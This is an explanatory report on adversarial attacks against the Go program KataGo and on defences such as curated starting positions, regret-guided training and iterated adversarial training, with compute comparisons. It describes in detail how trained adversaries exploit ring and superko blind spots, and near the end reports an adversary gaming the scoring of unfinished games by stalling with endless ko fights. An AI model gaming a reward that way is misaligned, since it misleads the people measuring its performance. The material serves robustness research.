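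This looks like a very rough ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributes. The transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, against 21,681 for the KataGo network of mid-2022, so rare openings had far less opportunity to arise by chance in its training. Its architecture was also different, but that is a less likely cause, because early versions of KataGo had the same weakness with a convolutional network. The evidence is also limited to a single game. A clean test would be to train the same network twice with equal compute, once with the seeded games and once without, and then play many games from this opening.

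The loss is still informative because the Flying Dagger, unlike a composed problem, occurs in professional games, and the program's own moves led to it. Self-play from the normal starting position had produced a network of roughly professional strength that still mishandled an opening its opponents knew well.

### Starting positions from the program's own games

Choosing positions by hand takes expertise, so researchers have looked for automatic rules. One rule is to start near the end of the game and work backwards, like the staged learner in the 20-step task. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* that Björnsson tried this with AlphaZero in 2023 and that it sped up training, mostly in the early phases.

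*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) contains the most careful comparison with the normal start. Its method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions. Each training game begins from the normal start with a fixed probability and otherwise from a position drawn at random from the archive. The program then plays against itself as usual. In two of the four versions, the archive holds positions from earlier self-play games, and in the other two it holds positions that the program examined during its searches, many of which it never reached in a game.

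Trudeau and Bowling compared all four with standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a 9-by-9 board. They tuned each method's settings separately, then ran each method 30 times. Training lasted 600 learning steps in Connect Four and 900 in Go. Each step follows a fixed number of new training positions, and the program searches once for every position it records, so equal numbers of steps should mean roughly equal compute. The versions that archive searched positions are an exception, because they play additional full games just to fill the archive.

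| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero | After 300 steps | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 48–58% | 59–64% |
| 9-by-9 Go | 75–80% | 64–67% |

The ranges cover the four versions. In Go, much of the gain was in speed. The advantage was large early on and then shrank, and all the methods finished with similar win rates against a fixed reference opponent.

The researchers offer several explanations. AlphaZero plays random moves only near the start of a game, so it sees less variety later on. Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions, especially deep in the game. Its games were also shorter, so it finished more of them, and each finished game provides one independent result to learn from. In Go, AlphaZero completed about 75 games per learning step, while every version of Go-Exploit completed at least 147.

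They also tested how accurately each trained network predicted the outcome of games from the normal start. In Go, the average squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero, which had trained only on such games, and between 0.214 and 0.241 for the versions of Go-Exploit. Training from other positions therefore need not weaken play from the normal start, at least when those positions come from the program's own games.

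In Connect Four, Trudeau and Bowling also added KataGo's methods for varying games to AlphaZero. This helped slightly, but much less than the archive did.

An archive of this kind requires no expert, but it can contain only positions that the program has played or considered. It may also hold many copies of the same position, so a random draw favours common positions. Training games will therefore rarely start from positions with ring-shaped groups if self-play rarely produces them.

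### Returning to misjudged positions

Tsai and colleagues changed the way the program draws from its archive. Late in training most positions hold few surprises, so a random draw mostly returns to things that the program already knows. Their method favours positions with high regret, which they define for a position *sₜ* in a finished game as

R(sₜ) = 1/(T − t) · Σ (V(sᵢ) − z)²

The sum runs from that position to the end of the game at move *T*. V(sᵢ) is the search's estimate for the move the program played at each point, and *z* is the final result. Regret is high if the estimates kept favoring one outcome and the game ended in the other.

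Positions that came up only in search have no game result of their own, so an added part of the network has to estimate their regret. Predicting exact regret proved difficult because nearly all positions have regret close to zero and the high values fall as the program learns. The researchers therefore trained the network mainly to rank positions by regret. After each game, the top-ranked position becomes a candidate for a place in a small store, which held 100 positions in the main experiments. Half of all games then start from a stored position. With the settings they used, a position with twice the regret of another is about a thousand times as likely to be chosen. After each replay, the program updates the position's regret, so positions it has mastered gradually drop out.

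The team compared this method with AlphaZero and a version of Go-Exploit in three games. They played the trained networks against one another and against established programs: KataGo in 9-by-9 Go, a conventional search program in 10-by-10 Othello and the former champion MoHex in 11-by-11 Hex. The last row below comes from a separate experiment, in which the team used all three methods to continue training a network that was already strong.

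| Win rate against an established program | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit | Regret-guided starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 Go | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10-by-10 Othello | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11-by-11 Hex | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |
| 9-by-9 Go, from a strong network | 70.2% | 69.2% | 78.2% |

Regret-guided training finished an average of 77 Elo points above AlphaZero, which corresponds to winning about 61% of games between them, and 89 points above Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit led AlphaZero early in training, but by the end it was ahead only in Othello. But against the established programs, Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero in all three games, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the opponent.

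In these runs, each method trained on the same number of positions, but not for the same computing time. Regret-guided training took about 25% longer per round with the team's small network but only about 3% longer with the larger network in the last row, which makes the larger network's result more convincing. The strong network had taken about 1,060 GPU-hours to train and beat KataGo in 69.3% of games. About 100 more hours of ordinary self-play, or of Go-Exploit, barely changed this figure, while the same amount of training from misjudged positions raised it to 78.2%. But the team repeated each experiment only twice.

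Tsai and colleagues also report that the average regret of stored positions fell between entry and removal, from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go. They take this as a sign that the program corrects its mistakes. Part of the fall would happen without any learning, because a position enters the store after a game in which the program's predictions were unusually wrong, and they will probably be less wrong in the next game from that position.

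The definition of regret has a serious gap for adversarial robustness because it compares the program's estimate with the result of a game the program plays against itself. If both copies misjudge a position, such as one with a ring of stones, in the same way, its regret can be close to zero. The method is therefore good at finding only mistakes that self-play occasionally exposes. Trudeau and Bowling, and Tsai and colleagues, measured strength against ordinary opponents, not against adversaries trained to beat the finished networks, so their results don't show how much either method would help against an attack.

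### Situations found by search

Another approach is to generate situations and keep those in which the agent does badly. No expert has to write them down, and the agent need not have encountered them before. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues developed such a method, MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024). They applied it to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated 11-a-side football and controls each player separately. TiZero had learned through self-play and a hand-made curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks.

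MADRID is an evolutionary search that stores game situations in a grid, arranged by the ball's location on the pitch and by reference policy. The reference policies are other football-playing agents with which TiZero is compared. The search takes a stored situation, alters it slightly and measures TiZero's regret in the new one, which is how far TiZero falls short of what the reference policy shows to be possible. This differs from the prediction error that Tsai and colleagues use. A new situation replaces the one in its cell if it produces more regret. Over many repetitions, the grid fills with situations from all over the pitch in which TiZero does badly, whereas a search for the single worst case might return many variants of the same failure.

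The search found several previously unnoticed weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a later account, reports that TiZero finished poorly in front of goal in some situations and misunderstood the offside rule. That work then applies the approach to a different class of systems with far more users. Samvelyan and colleagues used MADRID to diagnose TiZero but did not retrain the agent on the situations they found, so the football results do not show whether these situations would make good starting positions.

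MADRID needs much less expertise than writing positions by hand, but someone still has to choose the features that define the grid. Ball location is a natural choice in football, where different mistakes tend to happen in different parts of the pitch. The equivalent in Go is less obvious. A grid that recorded whether one group encircles another would probably find ring-shaped groups quickly, but only a person who already suspected a problem with rings would think to include that feature. The choice of features also limits what the archive can hold. If two unrelated mistakes occur with the ball in the same place and against the same reference policy, the archive keeps only the worse one.

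The reference policies matter just as much, because a mistake shows up as regret only if some reference policy does better. MADRID can therefore detect shared blind spots that the prediction-error version of regret can't, provided at least one reference policy lacks the blind spot. In Go, a set of earlier KataGo networks would probably all have the blind spot for rings. A reference player that knew how to capture rings would solve this, but finding such a player was the hard part of discovering the cyclic attack.

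A generated situation also leaves out how the game got there. The search can place the ball and the players directly, while an opponent has to reach the same arrangement from kick-off against an agent that is trying to win. Some high-regret situations may therefore never arise in a real match, and training on them would waste games on positions no attacker could reach. A live adversary that starts from the normal opening avoids this problem because it reaches every position through play.

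## Curated positions in KataGo's public training run

In December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's public training run so that a small share of its self-play games started from positions containing the cyclic attack. This made the run an unplanned test of curated positions. Over the next year and a half, the researchers who had discovered the attack trained new adversaries against three of the resulting networks. Outsiders kept looking for ways around the defence, unlike in the earlier experiments with starting positions.

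### How Wu chose the positions

Wu took positions from games that the cyclic adversary had played during its training and evaluation, choosing moments when the attack was already under way. In a message that Wang and colleagues reproduce, he also describes spending several hours adding contrastive examples by hand, which are positions that look almost the same but should be judged differently. Some vary the number of liberties a group has, and others vary its number of eyes, which are empty points that the group encloses. A group with two real eyes is safe, but the opponent can eventually force a group to fill in a false eye. Wu included groups whose eyes look false but are real.

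Including contrasting positions with healthy rings probably matters a good deal. A network trained only on doomed rings could reduce its training error by evaluating every ring as doomed, and it would then misplay the healthy ones.

Wu picked some positions and composed others, so in the two papers on the attack, Wang and colleagues call the games "hand-selected" and Tseng and colleagues call the positions "hand-written".

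At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, and Wu wrote that he did not know whether such a low rate would have any effect. Go players online then found other configurations of the attack. Wu added these, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent, still a small part of the 14% of games that start from custom positions. The rest of the training continued as before, to protect the program's strength in ordinary games.

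The expert work took only several hours, but it came after 2,223 GPU-days of training the adversary. Professionals and amateurs had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness in that time. They did not know about it themselves until their adversary used it. KataGo's run is therefore evidence about what curated positions can do once an attacker has found a weakness, but not evidence that experts could have found this one unaided.

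### Three rounds of attack

The researchers first retrained the original cyclic adversary against a network from May 2023. They then trained two adversaries against a network from December 2023. They called one "continuous" because they kept updating the version of KataGo it played, and the other "gift", after its strategy. A final adversary, "big", targeted a network from May 2024.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
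|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022, before seeding | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 1,600 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Continuous (cyclic) | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous (cyclic) | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Continuous (cyclic) | 4,096 | 3% |
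| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Big (cyclic) | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big (cyclic) | 65,536 | 56% |

The original attack became much less effective over about six months. The adversary won all 50 games against the last network before the seeding, which played with 200 visits. Against the May 2023 network, it won only 5.9% of 2,000 games, even when KataGo played without search. Two months into the seeding, Wu reported in a forum comment that the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many ring positions and were still improving with each new network, although some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn.

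Retraining the adversary was enough to make the attack work again. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the main visible change was that the ring moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. The retrained adversary had adapted to its new target but did worse against the undefended mid-2022 network, where its win rate fell from 97% to 56%.

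Seeding did increase the compute needed for the attack. Wang and colleagues extended the training curve by eye and guessed that a win rate above 90% against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. That is more than four times the compute used for the original adversary, which had a higher win rate against the undefended network.

By December 2023, the amount of data KataGo had trained on since the seeding began was about 3.3 times the May total. The continuous adversary still won most of its games at 4,096 visits. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied the shape more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeding left fewer attacks that worked, so the adversary had to use a narrow one.

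The gift attack relies on the superko rule rather than on rings. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. Normally KataGo would capture one stone back, but that would recreate an earlier position, so the move is illegal. The adversary uses the extra time to make a second eye for a group that should have died. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo gave away two stones at move 344, and three moves later the adversary's dead group was alive. The same thing happened on the other side of the board, and KataGo lost.

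The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. With more search, KataGo finds the problem quickly because the consequences are always only a few moves away, and the attack's win rate drops sharply beyond about 1,000 visits. The 91% win rate is therefore not comparable with the continuous adversary's 65% at 4,096 visits. The failure is still serious, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman at just 64 visits.

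Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games. The big adversary then beat the May network with a larger, oblong ring. It trained against that network for only 293 GPU-days, and its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

Pelrine, the Go player on the research team, also tried the new attacks against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous adversary's method against KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, the last move threatening the ring also made a valuable capture elsewhere, which may have hidden its purpose. With the big adversary's method, he won on his third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits. He managed the gift attack only against KataGo without search. The network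 was much easier to beat with one kind of ring than with the other, so the curated positions had covered the cyclic attack unevenly.

### How much the seeding explains

There was no otherwise identical run without the curated positions to compare with KataGo's public run. In March 2023, the project also increased the amount of search in its self-play games and introduced a new network design. Either change could have affected how KataGo handles rings.

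Several observations suggest that the seeding was nevertheless the main reason the original attack stopped working. The attack's success rate began to fall soon after the positions were added. Wang and colleagues found the same decline in networks of three different designs that learned from the same self-play games. All three improved at about the same rate for a given amount of data, which the new design cannot explain.

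The researchers also compared the internal activations of nine versions of KataGo on the same ring position. The versions were taken at roughly equal intervals of training, two of them from after the seeding began. The activations of the two seeded networks differed much more from those of the mid-2022 network than the activations of the other six did. In one late layer, the change was concentrated in a few channels, which are maps of the board that the network computes. The same channels changed when the researchers kept the mid-2022 network and broke the ring by recolouring a single stone. This suggests that seeding altered the part of the computation that handles rings.

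Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program and a small convolutional network without curated positions, which makes these runs the closest available comparison to KataGo's seeded training. Both networks became vulnerable to the cyclic attack early in training and showed no sign of recovering as they grew stronger. But both runs used a tiny fraction of KataGo's compute, so ordinary self-play might still have fixed the problem eventually.

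Of the two drops in win rate after February 2024, the continuous adversary's is much stronger evidence that the curated positions worked. This adversary had successfully attacked every network of the new design, going back to March 2023, and its win rate fell only when Wu added its positions, which makes them a very likely cause. The gift adversary depended heavily on its exact target, and won no games against the mid-2022 network even when that network used only four visits. Its win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% by the May 2024 network, but a few more months of training might have stopped such a specialised attack even without the curated positions.

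Each win rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, so the rise from 47% to 65% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to attack. The adversaries were trained differently, and some did better by luck. The big adversary beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, even though the continuous adversary had trained against KataGo networks from that period for almost four times as long. The December network had therefore been open to a better attack than the one the researchers first found.

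This run also doesn't show whether Wu chose the wrong positions or used too few. Seeded games made up only a few tenths of a percent of the run, and nobody has tried ten or a hundred times as many. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical. The results also don't show which method would have protected KataGo better, because the project never used an equal amount of compute on games against the adversary itself.

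### Why rings are hard to learn

Wu's explanation begins with how a convolutional network can count liberties. In each layer, every point on the board receives information only from the points around it, so information about a distant liberty has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. For example, if a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and touches one more, it can pass a count of four to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the counts can go all the way round and come back, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

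The network handles small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, without trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear constantly. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The faulty method of counting is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time, so training does little to replace it with a more complicated one.

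Wu had good evidence that the ring itself caused the misjudgement. When he edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, which combines the network's design with the lack of data.

The part about the network's design has not held up well. In a transformer, every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. Yet the transformer program of Tseng and colleagues lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary, even with 65,536 visits. In a position the researchers built on an 11-by-11 board, Black is winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to under 2%. Convolution may make the mistake easier to learn, but a network can make the mistake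 without it.

Scarcity of data fits the results better, but it does not seem to be the whole problem. A small number of seeded games changed KataGo's predictions within two months, as one would expect if the network had seen too few rings. However, later cyclic attacks still succeeded. If scarcity were the only problem, the first set of positions should have taught KataGo about rings in general, and those attacks should have failed.

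Wu attributes their success to the many ways rings can differ. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview, he describes many details that affect a race between two groups to capture each other. The groups can have different numbers of liberties, some shared and some not. There may be eyes, and their size matters. Repeated captures can decide the race, and sometimes three or four groups are involved. Even eight such features with three possible values each would give 6,561 combinations, without counting the ring's size or its place on the board.

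Self-play covers enough of these combinations in ordinary fights for the network to learn them well, but for rings the network has to rely on whatever positions people add. Wu says that the usual rule for telling real eyes from false ones also fails in a ring. Roughly, the rule is that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but two eyes that look false by this rule can keep a ring-shaped group alive. The network can therefore judge a ring to be safe when it is about to die, or dead when it is safe.

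The rounds of attack match this account closely. Each time Wu added positions from a cyclic attack, that attack became much less effective, and a new adversary won with a ring in a different place, of a different size or with a different shape inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, the same defence works each time, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. KataGo seems to need examples of each case, whereas a person can learn the principle from a few.

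Seeding evidently protected KataGo against some attacks that were not in its training data. The retrained attacks took more compute to reach a given win rate than the original attack, and the continuous adversary had to use a much narrower range of shapes. However, a determined attacker could still find other attacks that worked.

Curated positions worked better against the Flying Dagger opening, probably because it has far fewer variants. Wu added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training, and Wang and colleagues describe the weakness as solved. The sequence begins from a familiar arrangement in the corner, so people can write out most of the important branches, whereas a ring can form almost anywhere, out of almost anything. For ladders, which are long chases across the board in which each side has only one sensible move, Wu wrote a separate routine that works out the result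 and passes it to the network, instead of relying on training. This was possible because a ladder follows a simple rule, but nobody has written an equally simple routine for fights around a ring.

The gift attack shows a limit of curated positions, although Wu's account of rings does not explain the attack. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the weakness had probably existed for some time. None of the positions he had added could have helped with it, because he did not know it existed.

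### KataGo since 2024

In the interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, which he attributes to the examples people have added by hand. He says it remains an unsolved research problem because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable in positions of this kind. He expects there will always be some configuration with a large enough ring and unusual enough details to make the network fail.

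Go Magic published the interview on 23 March 2026, but it is an edited version of a podcast that may have been recorded earlier. The interviewer says the research on the attack was done "a year or two ago", so Wu may have been describing networks from before 2026.

His assessment is also consistent with an attacker winning often, because the attacker can steer games towards the few ring positions that KataGo still misjudges. The May 2024 network had learned to handle the original attack and nearly all of the continuous adversary's games, but it still lost three games in four to the big adversary at 4,096 visits.

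There appears to be no published attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. Even in May 2024, Tseng and colleagues did not test the strongest network available, because the project had just begun to release larger ones and attacking those would have required changes to the researchers' software. In the summer of 2026, KataGo released a network design based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but does not mention rings. The earlier transformer's losses suggest that the new design may still have the weakness, although the earlier program was much weaker and had trained without curated positions.

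A public match in July 2026 tested KataGo against a human in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program 2–1 after months of studying it. He received a two-stone handicap and won the deciding game by 11.5 points, playing for territory and avoiding big fights. In the first round of attacks on KataGo, by contrast, Pelrine used the cyclic method to beat a KataGo bot that started with nine extra stones.

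## Training against a live attacker in Go, and what each method cost

Wu could add positions from an attack on KataGo only after someone else had found the attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to find attacks first by training both the attacker and the defender, hoping that after enough rounds there would be no attacks left to find. They ran out of compute after nine rounds, with the last adversary still winning. They recorded the compute used in every round, which allows a fairly detailed comparison with KataGo's public run.

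### Nine rounds of defence and attack

The experiment began with the original cyclic adversary and the mid-2022 KataGo network, which predates the seeding. In each round, the victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. Each started from its own previous version. Victim 1 trained against the original adversary, adversary 1 against victim 1, and so on up to adversary 9, which the team used only to test the last victim.

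In the defence runs, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the other 82% as ordinary self-play, to preserve its general strength. The team based this mixture on an experiment that used less compute, in which they trained the mid-2022 network on ten blends of existing records of both kinds of game. They settled on 90% self-play data, because with 80% or less the network often became much worse against an unmodified copy of itself, and with 95% or more it learned to beat the adversary more slowly.

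That 90% refers to data, not games, since a self-play game supplies about twice as much data:

(2 × 0.82) / (2 × 0.82 + 0.18) ≈ 0.90

Even so, 18% is more than 200 times the share of games Wu first seeded in KataGo's training run. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness than he did and were willing to lose some strength in ordinary games.

In these games, the victim used 300 visits per move and the adversary used 600. About half of the adversary's visits used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, and the rest used the adversary's own, much smaller network, so the two players used roughly the same compute per move.

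The team stopped each defence run when the victim's win rate levelled off, except in the first round, where it levelled off after 14 GPU-days but they continued to 61 in the hope of reaching 100%. They then chose a version by hand, preferring one where the versions just before and after it also had high win rates. The attack runs had no consistent stopping rule. The team aimed for a high win rate against a victim with many visits, and when that became too slow they limited the length of the run.

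Old attacks stayed in the victim's training data throughout. A KataGo network trains on a sliding window of recent positions, and the victim's window, which began at 68 million positions, was large enough to hold the games from every earlier round. Victim 9 was still learning from games against the original adversary. The team had not planned this, but they think it helps explain why each victim kept beating all the earlier adversaries. Heinrich and Silver's poker agents also needed a record of their whole history to keep improving. The Go adversaries had smaller windows and longer runs, so each round's data was gone before the next round ended, yet they still beat the older victims.

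### What the nine rounds achieved

With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with. Few reached 100%, although the adversaries play badly apart from their one trick. Every victim remained easy to beat when it used very few visits.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most victim visits in the adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
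| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

From round 4, the attack seemed to be getting much harder. Adversary 1 had reached 1,024 victim visits in 238 GPU-days, while adversary 5 reached only 32 visits in 862 GPU-days. But adversary 9 won 59% of its games against victim 9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, even though it never trained against a victim with more than 512 visits.

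The middle victims were probably no more robust than the last one. Adversary 9 also beats all of them, even at 4,096 visits, so attacks on them existed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversaries 5, 6 and 8 got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. Attacks on those victims may still have taken longer to find, which would also be a kind of robustness.

The team also doubted that the victims learned much from defending against weak adversaries. A separate test supports that doubt. The team played all the victims against the continuous adversary, which they had trained against KataGo's seeded network of December 2023. The victims' results improved up to victim 4 and then levelled off, so the experiment may have included only about four rounds of useful defence.

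All nine adversaries used rings, though the details changed. Adversary 2 built a very large group inside the ring. Adversaries 4 to 6 first marked out territory with a small group at its edge, then let the victim come in and cut that group off. Adversaries 7 and 8 built inner groups containing kos, points where the two sides can take turns capturing a single stone. Adversary 9 ended up with a diamond of four stones. As in KataGo's public run, each change was enough to beat a victim that had just learned to handle the previous version.

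Tseng and colleagues report that adversary 9 took 26% as much compute as victim 9, but both totals include adversaries 0 to 8, counting the original as 0. The adversary's total of 7,337 GPU-days covers adversary 9 and all its ancestors, while the victim's total of 28,296 covers the victim and the adversaries it trained against. Removing adversaries 0 to 8 from the victim's total alone leaves about 21,960 GPU-days and raises the ratio to 33%. An attacker who already had adversary 8 would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days, which is less than 4% of the original 28,296.

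Victim 9 also lost some of its ordinary strength. The team estimate that at 4,096 visits it is 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from, and it lost 66% of their direct games. It is still far stronger than any human. Some of the loss may have come not from the games against the adversary but from switching off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, including handicap games and random opening moves, which the team did to keep the software simple.

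### A cost ledger

Over the nine rounds, attack took 18 times as much compute as defence. Without adversary 9, which contributed nothing to the defence, the attack total falls to 4,109 GPU-days and the ratio to about 15 to 1.

These figures partly reflect the team's inexperience with the method. The figure of 238 GPU-days for adversary 1 is the team's estimate of what the run should have taken. It took 703 because a poor setting slowed it. In round 4, the team used about 420 GPU-days on games against half-trained versions of the victim, which they later thought they could have skipped. In the following rounds, they started each adversary against the finished victim playing with very few visits.

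The original adversary had already taken 2,223 GPU-days. The compute behind victim 9's defence was therefore

282 + 4,109 + 2,223 ≈ 6,600 GPU-days

on top of the 21,681 for the mid-2022 network, an increase of about 31%.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for KataGo's seeding, but a rough estimate is possible. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's total training compute rose from 23,099 GPU-days just before the seeding began to 33,482 in December 2023, an increase of about 10,400. If seeded games use as much compute as other games, the original share of 0.08% comes to about 8 GPU-days. Wu later put the share at a few tenths of a percent, and 0.3% would come to about 31 GPU-days. Both estimates are probably a little high, because seeded games start partway through and so tend to be shorter.

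| GPU-days | Live attacker, nine rounds | Seeding, to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Games aimed at the weakness | About 51 | About 8 to 31 |
| Ordinary games alongside | About 231 | About 10,350 |
| Original adversary | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| Later adversaries used for defence | 4,109 | 0 |
| Total without ordinary games | About 6,400 | About 2,250 |

The first two entries for the live attacker split the 282 GPU-days of defence in proportion to the number of games, which assumes that every game took about the same amount of compute.

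Seeding itself adds almost no compute, but the positions came from the original adversary, whose training accounts for most of the total. A defender who wanted only the positions could have stopped training the adversary sooner. Wang and colleagues report that it was already winning 65% of games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days, and 94% after 1,206.

The gap between the totals nearly closed two months later, in February 2024, when Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries. Training those two, including an intermediate adversary that the continuous one was based on, had taken about 3,950 GPU-days beyond the compute they shared with the original adversary. This brought the total for the attackers behind KataGo's curated positions to about 6,200 GPU-days, compared with 6,300 for the attackers that victim 9 trained against. Most of the difference in the table therefore comes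 from how many attackers each project had trained by the earlier date, and very little from where its training games began.

Wu did not have to train any of these adversaries, because the researchers were testing his program for their own purposes and gave him the results. A developer who attracts that kind of attention gets the most expensive part for free. Other developers would have to train attackers themselves or rely on experts to notice the weakness unaided.

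The table also leaves out the time that Wu and online Go players spent on positions. This work takes little time for one weakness, but the few people who can judge the positions must repeat it for each new one.

The compute for ordinary games is the hardest to attribute. KataGo's volunteers would have contributed those games anyway, so seeding added almost no compute. A developer with a finished network and no plans to train it further could not realistically plan on only the 31 GPU-days of seeded games, because the network would need ordinary games too. The live-attacker experiment is a better guide for such a developer. It started from a finished network and used about 231 GPU-days of ordinary games, though the network lost some strength.

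### Does a live attacker teach less per game?

Tseng and colleagues claim that live play is less sample-efficient than seeding. Their records and those of Wang and colleagues allow a rough check of this claim, because both methods were at one point used to try to stop the original cyclic adversary.

KataGo's May 2023 network had trained for 973 million steps since the seeding began, where a step is one position shown to the network. Victim 1 levelled off after 16 million steps. Multiplying each number by the share of adversarial material gives the amount of relevant practice:

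| | Seeding, to May 2023 | Live attacker, until victim 1 levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 973 million | 16 million |
| Adversarial share | 0.08% to 0.3% | About 10% of data, 18% of games |
| Steps on adversarial material | About 0.8 to 2.9 million | About 1.6 million |
| GPU-days on adversarial games | About 2 to 8 | About 2.5 |

On these figures, the two methods needed similar amounts of practice. The seeded column is probably too high, because the adversary's win rate had already dropped sharply after several hundred million steps, well before May, and because seeded games are shorter and so supply a smaller share of the positions than of the games. Correcting for both might show that seeding was a few times more efficient, but the figures don't support an advantage of ten or a hundred times.

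A single game suggests an advantage of similar size. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which adversary 9 beat victim 9 at 65,536 visits. The adversary completed its diamond at move 39, and by move 80 the victim had formed a ring around it. The adversary finished encircling the ring at move 193, when the ring was already lost, and captured it at move 231. A seeded game starting at move 80 would have skipped the first third of the play and recorded both sides' moves instead of one side's. For the same number of moves played, it would have given the network about three times as many positions with a ring on the board.

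However, some positions teach the network more than others. The live adversary can finish the capture, while a copy of the network attacking from a seeded position may let the ring escape. Wu's contrastive examples probably helped the network recognize safe rings, which an adversary that always tries to kill the ring has no incentive to produce.

The share of adversarial games matters more for speed than for efficiency. Victim 1, which played 18% of its games against the adversary, needed a few weeks of one processor's time. The seeded network reached a comparable point only after nearly 2,800 GPU-days of mostly unrelated training. This was not a problem for KataGo, but a developer who must fix a known weakness quickly would want a much higher share of adversarial games, whichever method supplies them.

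### Does it scale without experts?

Live training needs no hand-written positions, so a developer can run more rounds by adding compute. Training the defender took about 31 GPU-days per round on average, a tiny fraction of the 21,681 used to train the original network. Training the attacker took about 570 and became the bottleneck.

An attacker's training games take more compute as the victim's search grows, and attacks found against low-visit victims do not always work against high-visit ones. The team normally moved an adversary on to a stronger victim once it was winning 75% of its games. For victims with 256 or 512 visits and above, they often waited until it was winning 90%, because learning a little more slowly from low-visit games took less compute than moving on to higher-visit ones.

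The bottleneck for curated positions is domain knowledge. Seeded games take so little compute that Wu could have added many more types of position if anyone had known which ones to add. More processors would not have helped him directly. Tseng and colleagues are right that live play is more scalable in this respect, but it did not scale very far in their experiment.

The victims' defence runs needed no Go expertise, but the attack runs needed a lot of supervision. While training the gift adversary, the team noticed that many games were reaching the 900-move limit because the adversary had learned to prolong them with endless ko fights. The software scored unfinished games on the current board, so the adversary could win a game it would have lost if play had continued. The team began counting unfinished games as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. They then penalised these games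 more heavily than the worst ordinary defeat, and the adversary stopped stalling.

Someone who understood Go scoring had to recognise that as a problem. Recognising it takes less expertise than composing a set of contrasting ring positions, and the fix covers all later games. However, this was in a game with exact rules and an automatic referee.

### Which defence held up better?

Neither defence withstood sustained attack. At 4,096 visits, victim 9 lost a smaller share of games to adversary 9 than the December 2023 and May 2024 KataGo networks lost to the cyclic adversaries trained against them. At 65,536 visits, its loss rate was between theirs. The team also gave the adversaries different amounts of training, so these loss rates do not show which method works better.

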